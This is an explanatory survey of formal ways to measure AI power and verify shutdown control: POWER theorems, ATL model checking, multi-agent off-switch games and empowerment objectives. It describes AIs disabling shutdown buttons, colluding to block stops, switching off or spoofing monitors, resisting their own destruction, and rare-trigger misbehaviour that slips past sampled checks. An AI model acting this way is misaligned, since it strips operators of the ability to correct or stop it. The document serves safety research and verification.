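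Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each one. One corresponds to the right door and the other two to the states behind it. With independent, uniform rewards, an agent in a Dreamland of n states can always go to the state with the highest reward and stay there, so its POWER is n/(n + 1) at every discount rate.

| States in Dreamland | POWER in Dreamland | Share of reward functions for which ending up there is average-optimal |
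|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 1/2 | 24% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 38% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 49% |
| 9 | 9/10 | 74% |

With two states, Dreamland ties with the right-hand room, whose POWER is 2/3, and with three it is ahead.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the threat by telling their systems about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that reply, but argues that it gives up the way of counting that produced the conclusion about shutdown.

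In ATL, duplicated states make no difference as long as they carry the same labels. If *shutdown* is the only proposition true in each Dreamland state, every ATL formula keeps the truth value it had with a single shutdown state. The reason is a relation between models called *alternating bisimulation*, which *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity* (2012) credits to Alur and colleagues. It pairs states of one model with states of another so that, for a given group of agents:

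- paired states have the same true propositions;
- for every choice of actions by the group in one state, the group has a choice in the other such that every result of the second choice is paired with some result of the first;
- the same condition holds with the two states exchanged.

If a pairing meets these conditions for every group, paired states satisfy the same ATL formulas. Here the modeller pairs each Dreamland state with the old shutdown state and every other state with itself. Every move from a Dreamland state leads to a Dreamland state, just as the only move from shutdown leads back to shutdown, so the conditions hold. The option count for shutdown therefore remains 2 however many states Dreamland has.

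If one Dreamland state had a way out, the pairing would fail, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G shutdown would be false in that state and true in the original. A checker can therefore prevent careless merging by testing whether supposedly identical copies leave the agent with the same abilities. Sometimes a weaker, one-way relation is enough. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) describes *alternating simulation* together with the part of ATL* that expresses what a group can enforce. If the AI can match in a simplified model everything it could do in a detailed one, and it cannot force its way out of shutdown in the simplified model, then it cannot do so in the detailed one.

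But a checker can't determine whether the copies should have the same label, so the dispute is now about choosing labels instead of counting reward functions. If the modeller gives each of the n Dreamland states its own name and adds targets for visiting it and for staying there, the count becomes 2n. Dreamland then ties with lower right at two states and overtakes it at three, as it does under POWER.

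That is some progress, because an inspector can choose labels to suit the question. An operator who wants to know whether a machine is safely off doesn't need to know how many sheep it has counted. An inspector who wants to predict whether an agent would enter Dreamland needs labels for the differences that matter to the agent, which can't be inferred from what matters to the operator.

### Replies open to defenders of the theorems

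A defender could limit the theorems to reward functions that give equally labelled states the same reward. With uniform rewards, Dreamland's POWER then returns to 1/2. Permutations would have to move whole labels instead of single states, which amounts to counting in the model with one shutdown state. This answers part of Thorstad's dilemma, since it keeps the counting argument while treating the Dreamland states alike. But the result now depends on first choosing which states to merge, and the theorems provide no basis for that choice.

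Another reply is that the Dreamland problem splits only one of the alternatives into many states. An agent outside Dreamland could presumably count sheep too. If both states behind the right door also come in n versions, one for each number of sheep, and the agent can move freely among them, POWER there is 2n/(2n + 1). For n = 3 that is 6/7, again more than Dreamland's 3/4. Turner and colleagues note that many environments factorize this way, with each state made up of several independent features. Dreamland then has more POWER only if it offers more distinct states than the agent could produce outside it. This reply seems strong against Dreamland as an easy technical fix, but it does not show that agents care about such distinctions.

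Defenders can also deny that the division into states is a free choice. Once designers have settled what a system can observe and do, its situation has a definite structure, and a goal can't depend on differences the system can't represent. Retargetability, a notion from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), could serve as a test. Outcomes would count separately only if changing the decision procedure's parameters would redirect it from one to another. If no training could make a system prefer 40 sheep to 41, those two states would count as one.

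The test can also work against the defenders. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but it hardly makes this person more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects more generally that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, although what matters is how systems will turn out given designers' choices. If realistic training could not redirect a system toward any outcome in which it disempowers people, the number of such outcomes would be irrelevant.

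## Who should count as opponent and as ally when power is measured?

The eight-state example has only one agent. Once a human or a second AI system can interfere, any measure of power depends on what we assume they will do. In ATL, we assume that they may do anything.

In version A of the button model, the AI cannot force *dead*, but it succeeds if the human waits while it disables the button. Requiring the AI to succeed "whatever the human does" can therefore understate the danger, because it measures the AI's power in the case that is best for its operators.

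The opposite reading, ⟨⟨a,h⟩⟩F dead, requires only that some play reaches *dead*, which can be true even for a harmless machine. Suppose the AI can only work, while the human can wait, press the button or take the button apart for maintenance. Some play then reaches *dead*, although the AI cannot contribute to it.

### Restricting the human to plausible behaviour

A middle course is to allow the human only plausible behaviour, such as pressing the button only after an alarm. Suppose two machines both follow version A's rule that a press takes precedence over sabotage in the same round. On the first, sabotage takes one round, and the alarm sounds once the button is dead. On the second, sabotage takes two rounds. Disabling the button in state *on* leads to state *alarm*, where the button still works, and disabling it again leads to *dead* unless the human presses it.

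| Assumption about the human | Can the AI force *dead* on the one-round machine? | Can the AI force *dead* on the two-round machine? |
|---|---|---|
| may press at any time | no | no |
| may press only after an alarm | yes | no |
| may press only after an alarm, and needs one round to react | yes | yes |
| may cooperate with the AI | yes | yes |

Under the alarm assumptions, the AI can force the sabotage to succeed when the warning lasts no longer than the human's reaction time. If the AI can also silence the alarm, it can force *dead* on both machines.

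The answer "no" for a human who may press after an alarm still gives little assurance, because such a human may also overlook the alarm. If the human always presses as soon as the alarm sounds, no play of the two-round machine reaches *dead*, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬dead is true. A model checker can't confirm that stronger assumption, which depends on the operators' training and attention.

The modeller can apply a restriction by deleting *press* from the human's actions in states without an alarm. Formulas about the human's own abilities still need the full model, because the human can press the button in those states even if they would not.

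As long as the restriction leaves the human at least one action in every state, the result lies between the two extremes. An AI strategy that succeeds against everything the human could do also succeeds when the human has fewer options. If the AI succeeds against a restricted human, at least one play reaches the target.

Some refinements of ATL restrict the coalition instead of its opponents. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (2025) adds an operator that considers only strategies whose individual parts are not dominated, meaning no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) points out that when a variant of ATL limits the coalition to simpler strategies, the other agents may still use any strategy. For the button, the modeller needs the reverse, with a limited human and an unlimited AI.

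People also break assumptions slightly, for example by responding to one alarm late. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) gives formulas several degrees of truth, so that small violations of the assumptions about opponents lead only to small violations of the coalition's goal. The paper shows that this adds no computational complexity, and checking a formula still takes polynomial time.

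### Power against fixed strategies

POWER averages the best reward an agent can get over many possible goals, so with several agents it also needs an assumption about how the others act. Stavrianos, mentored by Alex Turner, proposed one in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* in March 2021. In the comments, Turner recalls first thinking of power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts. On that view, the other players would minimise the agent's reward whatever its goal was. Turner decided this "wasn't quite right", and the published definition fixes the other players' strategies instead.

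In this setting, each player i receives a type tᵢ, which can affect its rewards, and all players then act once, at the same time. Let σ be a list of strategies, one for each player, which may include random choices. Then

POWER(i, σ) = the average over tᵢ of the maximum over i's actions of i's expected reward, given that the others follow σ.

Player i's own strategy in σ plays no part in this, because the definition replaces it with the best reply.

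If the AI's only goal in one round of version A is for the button to be dead at the end, and the human presses with probability q, the AI's best action is to disable the button, and its POWER is 1 − q. If the human presses once in a hundred rounds, its POWER is 0.99. The ability formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X dead is false whether the human presses that rarely or always.

Stavrianos then considers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number c however they play. The players' POWER adds up to at least c. It adds up to exactly c if and only if σ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

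When everyone follows σ, the players' expected rewards add up to c. Each player's POWER is at least its expected reward, because a best reply is at least as good as whatever σ prescribes. The sum of the players' POWER is therefore at least c, and it exceeds c if any player has a better reply than the one σ prescribes.

One round of the matching game illustrates the result. The AI picks a machine, and the human cuts the power to one. The AI receives 1 if it stays on, and the human receives 1 if it does not, so c = 1. If the AI always picks machine 1 and the human always cuts machine 1, the human's POWER is 1. The AI's POWER is also 1, because it could have picked machine 2, so the sum is 2. If each picks either machine with probability 1/2, neither can do better by changing strategy, so each has POWER 1/2 and the sum is 1.

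The post draws the idea of *power-scarcity* from this: one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense, and more so as agents get better at using their opportunities. The theorem supports this only for constant-sum games, where the players' interests conflict completely. For players with identical rewards, Stavrianos suspects that the sum of their POWER equals what they would have if everyone helped them. That can't hold for every σ. Suppose two drivers each receive 2 if both keep right, 1 if both keep left and 0 otherwise. If both keep left, each has POWER 1, although each could have 2 with the other's help.

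The commenter adamShimi was underwhelmed and thought the theorem formalized the fairly obvious point that the better one side plays in such a game, the less the others can achieve. Turner replied that the result had not been obvious beforehand. Turner had wrongly expected the sum to be constant under every σ, and valued having a proof that uses the same notion of power as the single-agent theorems. adamShimi became somewhat more positive but added that the definition moves the difficulty into σ, because someone must now find out what the other players will actually do. This seems to me the more serious objection for an inspector, who may have no reliable estimate of how often operators press a button.

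Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, disliked the consequence that total power is greatest when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner defended the consequence because a player's mistakes give the others opportunities, and the two did not reach agreement. Turner later added a notice to a copy of the post on Turner's website, warning that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI system's goals.

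### Measuring the human's power

An inspector may care more about what the AI leaves people able to do than about what the AI can do. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that an AI system should aim to increase human power, which they measure by how many goals a person can effectively attain. The system doesn't need to know which goals the person has.

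A goal is a set of states the person might want to reach. For each possible goal g, let V(g) be the probability that the person reaches it when trying to. The person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂ of the sum over all goals g of V(g)^ζ,

where the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Somebody who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth 0 bits.

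The definition uses two different assumptions about the AI. The person plans cautiously, as if the AI might take the worst action it has not made a binding commitment to avoid. But V(g) is the probability of success given what the AI actually does. Habits, errors and expectations about other people also affect the person's choices.

The button model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the game lasts one round, that the AI in fact always works, and that the human may want the next state to be *on*, *off* or *dead*. The human makes no errors, but chooses at random when both actions look equally good. With ζ = 2, the human's power is:

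| | AI has made no commitment | AI has committed to work |
|---|---|---|
| Version A (the press takes effect first) | 0.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Version B (the sabotage takes effect first) | −1 bit | 1 bit |

In version B without a commitment, a human who wants *off* thinks the AI might defeat the press, so pressing looks no better than waiting. The human therefore presses only half the time. The same happens with the goal *on*, so the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and its logarithm is −1. In version A, pressing always leads to *off*, and the sum is 1 + 1/4. After the commitment, the human can reliably reach either *on* or *off* in both versions. Heitzig and Potham say they assume such caution to give the AI a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic.

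Human error also limits how many options are useful. Suppose each of k actions leads to a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a larger β means fewer errors. Power is then highest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, which give the person 2.4 bits of power, compared with 4.2 bits for someone who never erred. An ATL-style option count would keep rising with every additional action.

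In a small simulation, a locked door separated a person from part of a grid. In all five runs, an AI agent trained only to increase the person's power learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace the cautious human with any given model of how people act on their goals. They then apply the approach to shutdown, using an AI system that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most parameter values, the AI disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless either button is too likely to be pressed or the human depends too much on the AI's help.

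This happens because the measure counts the AI as the human's ally. The human can attain more goals with the AI's help, and permanently losing that help usually outweighs the extra choice that a destroy button provides. An AI that increases human power by this measure may therefore make the no-sure-stop formula true for its own destruction. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such refusals are undesirable, since the AI refuses only when refusing increases measured human power. But the AI's own model of people determines that measurement, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking. They call for independent attempts to break the approach.

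### One hostile step

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure the harm that one member of a team could do to another. Suppose all agents follow fixed policies π. The *1-step adversarial power* of agent j over agent i in a state is how much i's expected return drops if j departs from π for one step to take the action worst for i, then resumes π. If all of j's actions in that step give i the same expected return, j has no power over i.

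In their simplest example, an agent can choose a productive action that earns 3 or a defensive action that earns 2. A hostile partner can reduce the 3 to 0 but cannot affect the 2. *Power regularisation* subtracts λ times the partner's power from the agent's objective, so the productive action is worth 3 − 3λ and the defensive one 2. The agent should choose the defensive action when λ is greater than 1/3.

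Ordinary equilibrium theory doesn't apply directly, because an agent's payoff now depends on what others could do as well as what they do. Li and Dennis prove that every finite game has an equilibrium for every λ. They construct a second game, in which an adversary sometimes takes over one agent for one step, and match its equilibria with those of the regularised game.

They tested two training methods in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two agents cook soups. The most productive arrangement yields 9 soups, but one agent uses a shared pot, where the other can ruin its soup with a wrong ingredient. With private pots, the agents can make 8. The better method, PRIM, reduced the power over the two agents from 217 and 204 to 86 and 77, and the average task reward from 104.9 to 94.4. In a variant in which a wrong ingredient causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points, agents trained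 only on the task left each other able to cause one. PRIM avoided this with a similar loss of reward.

This measure detects the danger in version A that ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F dead misses. If the human's policy is to wait and the AI's is to work, one hostile step by the AI disables the button permanently, and the AI's power over the human is what the human loses as a result. But it can miss slower sabotage. On the two-round machine, one hostile step only sets off the alarm before the AI returns to work. Li and Dennis leave hostility over several steps to future work.

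### Other AI systems as allies

Suppose a system has two shutdown buttons and two AI agents, a₁ and a₂. In each round, a₁ can block button 1, a₂ can block button 2, and the human can press one of them. The system shuts down permanently if the human presses an unblocked button.

The formula ⟨⟨a₁,a₂⟩⟩G ¬off is true because the agents can block both buttons in every round. Both ⟨⟨a₁⟩⟩G ¬off and ⟨⟨a₂⟩⟩G ¬off are false because the human can press the button that the other agent guards. Wang's laws about inability are consistent with such cases.

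The separate formulas fail because they treat the second AI as a possible opponent of the first. "Whatever the others do" includes the case in which a₂ leaves its button free for the human. Assuming such opposition is a poor choice for a safety check, since AI agents interfered with the shutdown of other agents in experiments by Knecht and colleagues.

The safer test puts every AI system whose loyalty is in doubt into one coalition. If all of them together cannot keep the system on, no smaller group of them can, so one check replaces checking each possible group separately. Confirming ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off, which treats all the AI agents as opponents of the human, is better still for the operators.

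However, a coalition formula may exaggerate the danger because it assumes that the members can adopt matching strategies. Two agents that never communicate might fail to do so, although in this example each only has to block its own button.

### Individually corrigible agents that override the human

Agents can also undermine human control without being allies. In the *off-switch game* of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human, who either approves the action or switches the agent off. Both receive the same payoff, but the agent is uncertain what that payoff will be. If the agent believes that the human chooses perfectly, waiting is always at least as good as acting at once.

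*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends this game to several agents and derives conditions for corrigibility in special cases. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask more generally whether agents that would each defer to a human when alone would also defer when together. They call an agent *individually corrigible* if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. A group is corrigible if it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to wait and, in every pure-strategy equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its alternatives.

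In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, and the joint payoff is the average of the two campaigns' payoffs, weighted by those shares. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true payoffs but sometimes chooses badly. The table gives the payoff that each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first.

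| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is individually corrigible, but only barely. When the other is off, it gets 0.49 by waiting and 0.48 by acting. But if both wait, agent 1 can improve from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then also does better by acting (0.10) than by waiting (0.03), and agent 1 has no reason to switch back. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to act. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do harm.

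Agrawal and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the payoffs of the separate actions simply add up. Each agent's contribution is then the same whatever the other does, and the group is corrigible exactly when each member is. Other ways of combining payoffs can break the result. If an agent's beliefs about its contribution are normally distributed, it prefers waiting only if the absolute value of its expected contribution is at most σ²/(2β), where σ is the standard deviation of that contribution and β measures the human's tendency to err. In the example, β is 1. When agent 2 acts, agent 1 expects its own action to add 0.38, which exceeds the limit of 0.16, so agent 1 acts too.

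This theorem is about incentives, since agent 2 changes what agent 1 prefers but not agent 1's ability to override the manager. By assumption, "act" launches a campaign despite the manager's kill switch, so agent 1 can force the launch of its own campaign whatever anyone else does, and ⟨⟨a₁⟩⟩X launched₁ is true whether or not agent 2 exists. If engineers removed the override, the formula would be false, and neither agent could launch a campaign without approval, whatever it believed.

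In the two-button system, by contrast, the agents gain an ability by combining, and nothing is known about their preferences. In the advertising example, an alliance might help the manager. Both agents expect more from waiting together (0.39 and 0.40) than from the equilibrium (−0.10 and 0.10), so a binding agreement to wait would suit them both. The agents cannot make one in this model because they choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication could help agents coordinate on waiting, but warn that it could also let them mislead each other.

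## What changes when knowledge is partial, outcomes are random or strategies are limited?

The ATL formulas so far describe a human who always knows the current state and can follow a strategy of any complexity, in a world where nothing happens by chance. Operators of AI systems often can't see what a system is doing, their equipment may fail at random, and they work from procedures they can remember. Extensions of ATL model each of these limits, and some of the earlier results change in these extensions.

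### Pressing only when the AI misbehaves

To represent partial knowledge, a modeller specifies which states look alike to each agent. As Bulling, Dix and Jamroga explain in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, a strategy must choose the same action in any two states that look alike to the agent using it. If the agent has memory, the rule applies to histories instead, and two histories look alike if their states look alike to the agent at every step. Strategies that obey the rule are called *uniform*.

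Suppose a running AI system is always in one of two states, *good* or *bad*. In every round the AI chooses whether to behave or misbehave, and the human chooses between wait and press. Pressing leads to *off*, which is permanent. If the human waits, the next state is *good* or *bad* according to the AI's choice. The play starts in *good*, and the human wants to press exactly when the AI is misbehaving:

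⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ((bad → X off) ∧ (good → X ¬off)).

This *targeted-stop formula* belongs to ATL*, because X off has no strategy quantifier of its own. If the formula lacked its second half, the human could satisfy it by pressing in the first round, before the AI has done anything wrong.

If the human can tell the two states apart, the formula is true at *good*, because the human can press in *bad* and wait in *good*. If the two states look alike, the human sees only a running system, so a uniform strategy can depend only on the number of rounds that have passed. If the strategy includes a press in some round, then in some outcome the human switches off an AI that has behaved throughout. If it never includes a press, then in some outcome the AI misbehaves and keeps running. The formula is therefore false, whether or not the human's strategy can use memory.

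The button still works as well as before. The interruptibility formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (¬off → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off) is true in both cases, because the human can press the button in any running state. But concealment removes the human's ability to press it when, and only when, there is a reason to. Testing only the button would not reveal this loss. ATL handles concealment better than persuasion, which left every formula's truth value unchanged.

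If the AI can switch off the monitor that distinguishes *good* from *bad*, the targeted-stop formula is false from the start, because the AI can switch it off first and misbehave later. The operators can repair this by labeling every unmonitored state *bad*, so that the human presses the stop button as soon as the screen goes dark. The repair fails if the AI can make the monitor show *good* permanently.

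The human's blindness has much less effect on formulas about the AI's abilities. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* objects that ATL still lets opponents use any strategy and so overestimates a blind human. But this makes no difference to the stay-on formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬off if the human can at least count rounds, because a blind human could produce, by luck, any sequence of presses and waits that defeats the AI's strategy. An inspector therefore has to check formulas about the human to find out which abilities the human loses through concealment.

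### Having a winning strategy without knowing which one

A human might face a console with two buttons, only one of which works, and be unable to tell which. The strategy "press button 1" switches the system off in one step if button 1 works, and "press button 2" does so if button 2 works. The human has a winning strategy in either case but doesn't know which strategy it is.

Logicians read ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ in two ways in such cases. On the *objective* reading, the human needs a uniform strategy that wins from the actual state, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off is true at the console. On the *subjective* reading, which Bulling and colleagues adopt, one strategy must win from every state that looks to the human like the actual one, so the formula is false. An inspector should use the subjective reading for the human, who needs to know what to do. The objective reading is more cautious for the AI, which may know more than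 the modeller assumed.

Memory matters when knowledge is partial, although it makes no difference to ATL formulas when agents have full information. A human who remembers the first attempt can press button 1 and then button 2, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off is true even on the subjective reading. A human without memory would press the same button forever if the console looked the same after a failed press. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, two robots push a carriage around a track with three positions, and each robot confuses two of the positions. The robots can bring the carriage to a chosen position and keep it there only if they remember their earlier steps, because they then know where they are after pushing in one direction for three steps.

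The choice of reading also affects the formula for gaining options. Suppose a human secretly locks a safe with one of two codes, and the AI then has a single attempt to open it. Before the human chooses, the AI has no strategy that guarantees F open. Afterward it does, on the objective reading, because one of the two codes is right. The gain formula is therefore true even though the AI hasn't learned which code that is.

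The subjective reading avoids this false gain. For a single agent with memory, it also restores the earlier law that an agent which can force its way to an option already has it. The earlier proof works again because such an agent can recognise when it has reached a state from which it knows how to win. So a password that the AI is sure to find, like the key on the hook, adds no eventual outcome to its option set.

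### Chance and thresholds

Probabilistic ATL adds a probability threshold to the strategy quantifier. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^(≥d) ψ is true when the agents in A have strategies that make ψ true with probability at least d, whatever the others do. The strategies may include random choices, and the model may include chance events.

Random choices change the result of the matching game, where neither side had a sure way to win with fixed strategies. If the human tosses a fair coin each round to decide which machine to cut, the AI survives each round with probability 1/2, whatever it does. The human therefore shuts it down within n rounds with probability 1 − 2^(−n), which exceeds 99.9% for n = 10. The human can't do better, because the AI can also toss a coin.

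Over an unlimited number of rounds, the probability of shutdown is 1, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩^(≥1) F off is true. The ordinary formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off remains false because it requires shutdown in every play, including the probability-0 play in which the AI guesses right forever. The no-sure-stop formula, ¬⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off, can thus be true of a system that the human is practically certain to stop, as long as the AI can't predict the coin.

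Thresholds also help with the button model, where the result depended on whether a press or simultaneous sabotage takes effect first. Suppose engineers find that the press takes effect first with probability r. If the human presses in the first round, the system shuts down with probability at least r. No strategy guarantees more, because the AI can disable the button in that round. Versions A and B are the cases r = 1 and r = 0. If r is 0.95, the human can meet a threshold of 0.95 but not one of 0.99.

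*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies probabilistic ATL to the Perun, an 11.5-metre research rocket built by the Polish company SpaceForest. In each state the rocket either continues or disengages its engine. The transition probabilities come from test flights and a simulator. A state is good if the rocket is close enough to where it should be at that moment, taking its speed and orientation into account.

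The researchers built three kinds of model. With time steps of 0.2 seconds, each has 5,602 states, and the results were:

| Model | The rocket finishes in a good state | The rocket finishes in a good state or with its engine disengaged |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, full information | yes | yes |
| Probabilities, full information | with probability 0.25, but not 0.5 | with probability 0.9 |
| Probabilities, sensors rounded to whole numbers | with probability 0.25, but not 0.5 | with probability 0.5, but not 0.9 |

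The last column is the closest to an emergency stop, and there the rocket loses its 0.9 guarantee when its sensor readings are rounded. The first row needs some caution, because if the rocket could finish in a good state whatever the weather did, it would also do so with probability 1 in the second row. The model without probabilities presumably lets the rocket choose between outcomes that chance decides in the other two models, which amounts to assuming that the weather will be whatever the rocket needs.

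Some answers also changed with the length of the time step. Kurpiewski and colleagues asked whether the rocket can ensure, with probability 0.5, that it is in a good state whenever its engine is disengaged. With full information, the answer was yes at steps of 1 second, no at 0.5, yes at 0.2 and no at 0.1. Because the answer depends so much on the step length, we can infer little from it about the actual rocket.

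### Strategies an operator could follow

An ATL strategy may assign a different action to every state, and no operator could memorise one for a model with thousands of states. *Natural strategies* are short lists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The agent follows the first rule in the list whose condition holds. The complexity of a strategy without memory is the total number of symbols in its conditions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^(≤k) ψ is true when the agents in A have a natural strategy of complexity at most k that guarantees ψ.

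*A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) presents the first tool for this logic and illustrates it with a coffee machine. The customer selects a drink if nothing has happened yet, pays once a drink is selected, and otherwise does nothing. This strategy has complexity 13, mostly because "nothing has happened yet" requires four negated propositions.

Consider an operator with ten warning lights who should press the button exactly when at least one is lit. A strategy with one rule for each light and a final rule to wait otherwise has complexity 11. No shorter strategy works, because the conditions have to mention every light. If complexity is limited to 10, the operator lacks this ability. If the engineers wire the lights to a single master alarm, two rules are enough ("if the alarm sounds, press; otherwise wait") and the complexity falls to 2. This improvement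 doesn't show up in ordinary ATL, where the operator could in principle press at the right time even without the alarm.

A positive result in this logic therefore gives some support to the claim that a real operator can intervene, because it shows that a procedure short enough for a manual exists. The tool also returns that procedure. But the bound measures only the length of the rules, not attention, speed or willingness to press. The riders who passed the trapped man on the escalator needed only one rule, and they still didn't press the button. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) adds a cost for each action and a budget that the agent can't refill. Its case study is about drones with limited batteries, but a budget could also represent the hours that operators have for investigating alarms.

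The bound on strategy complexity should apply to the human and not to the AI, because an AI with no simple strategy for avoiding shutdown may still have a complicated one, and a capable system might well find it.

### How hard the checking becomes

With full information, a checker can work backwards from the goal, one state at a time. This fails when the agent cannot tell some states apart, because choosing an action in one of them fixes the same action in the others. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard method for agents without memory. The checker guesses a complete uniform strategy, deletes every transition that the strategy rules out, and tests whether all the remaining plays reach the goal. Testing a guess is quick, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent can distinguish.

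The difficulty also depends on how the modeller writes the model down. Tools usually take a compact description in terms of variables, and He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, work out what this costs:

| Knowledge and memory | Model listed state by state | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | P-complete, linear time | EXP-complete |
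| Partial information, no memory | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Partial information, with memory | undecidable | undecidable |

P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and EXP those solvable in exponential time. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve if it may also consult a solver for NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check. P^NEXP is similar, except that the solutions may be exponentially long. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Bulling and colleagues give the first two results for listed models. For compact descriptions, He and colleagues proved the partial-information result, correcting an earlier classification, and cite older work for full information.

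They also found that, for formulas about a single step in a compactly described model, checking whether an agent knows how to win is harder than checking whether it can win. Checking the objective reading needs only polynomial memory (the class PSPACE), while checking the subjective reading is P^NEXP-complete.

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Alur and colleagues announced undecidability for agents with partial information and memory, based on unpublished work, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011) supplied a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any computer program, written as a Turing machine, they construct a game in which two agents can avoid an error state forever exactly when the program never halts. The agents see different things and cannot communicate. Each agent must act the same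 way in any two histories that look the same to it, and the construction uses this to copy symbols from one cell of the machine's tape to the next. An algorithm that could check the formula expressing the agents' ability to avoid the error state would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof needs a team of two, so it doesn't apply to a lone human. The problem is decidable for a lone human because a checker can track the set of states that the human considers possible, and a finite model has only finitely many such sets. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is also decidable for certain teams with *hierarchical* observation, where the members can be ranked so that each sees everything that those below see. An operator and a supervisor who can see all of the operator's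 screens would fit this pattern.

A coalition of several AI systems with different information and memory may not fit it. An inspector can avoid the problem by assuming that the AI systems see everything. If they can't force an outcome under that assumption, they can't force it with less information. This check takes time linear in the size of a listed model. The same assumption is unsafe for the human operators, because it could credit them with an ability that depends on things they can't see.

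### Tools and missing models

Current tools handle models of very different sizes, depending on the question:

| Tool | Kind of question | Reported size and time |
|---|---|---|
| ATL*AS | ATL* over finite plays | more than 3 million states in under 1.5 hours |
| VITAMIN | natural strategies | millions of states, with complexity up to about 10 for one agent |
| STV | probabilistic ATL, used for the Perun rocket | 5,602 states in up to 35 minutes; one property timed out after 4 hours at 11,210 states |

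The first figure comes from *ATL\*AS* (2025), which describes the tool of the same name. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* used MCMAS, an older checker with many extensions, for a game in which three workers attack and defend castles. Limiting what the opposing worker could see and remember raised the time to check one formula from 20 seconds to more than two hours.

Even with a much faster checker, an inspector of a real AI system would have no model to give it. The Perun's engineers could list two actions, define the states from flight data and compare their simulator with actual flights. For an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, there is no agreed list of states, actions or ways that operators might respond, and the state of its surroundings may include other people's computers. If the modeller leaves out an action, the check can wrongly show that the agent cannot do something.

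Nayebi proved that when an attacker can modify an AI agent arbitrarily, no algorithm can decide, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof takes an arbitrary program and builds an agent that idles unless the program halts, in which case it takes a catastrophic action. An algorithm that could decide whether such agents ever misbehave would again solve the halting problem.

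The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, and it doesn't apply to finite models. If the agent's memory and its environment are both finite, there are finitely many configurations, and a checker can in principle explore them all. Nayebi lists restricting the class of agents as one way to avoid the theorem's limit, but thinks developers are unlikely to accept it. Nayebi instead develops a randomised check that examines only a limited number of steps and runs in polynomial time. If such a check relies on sampled runs, it is unlikely to catch very rare violations. For example, an agent that misbehaves only when 40 coin tosses all come up heads would almost always pass.

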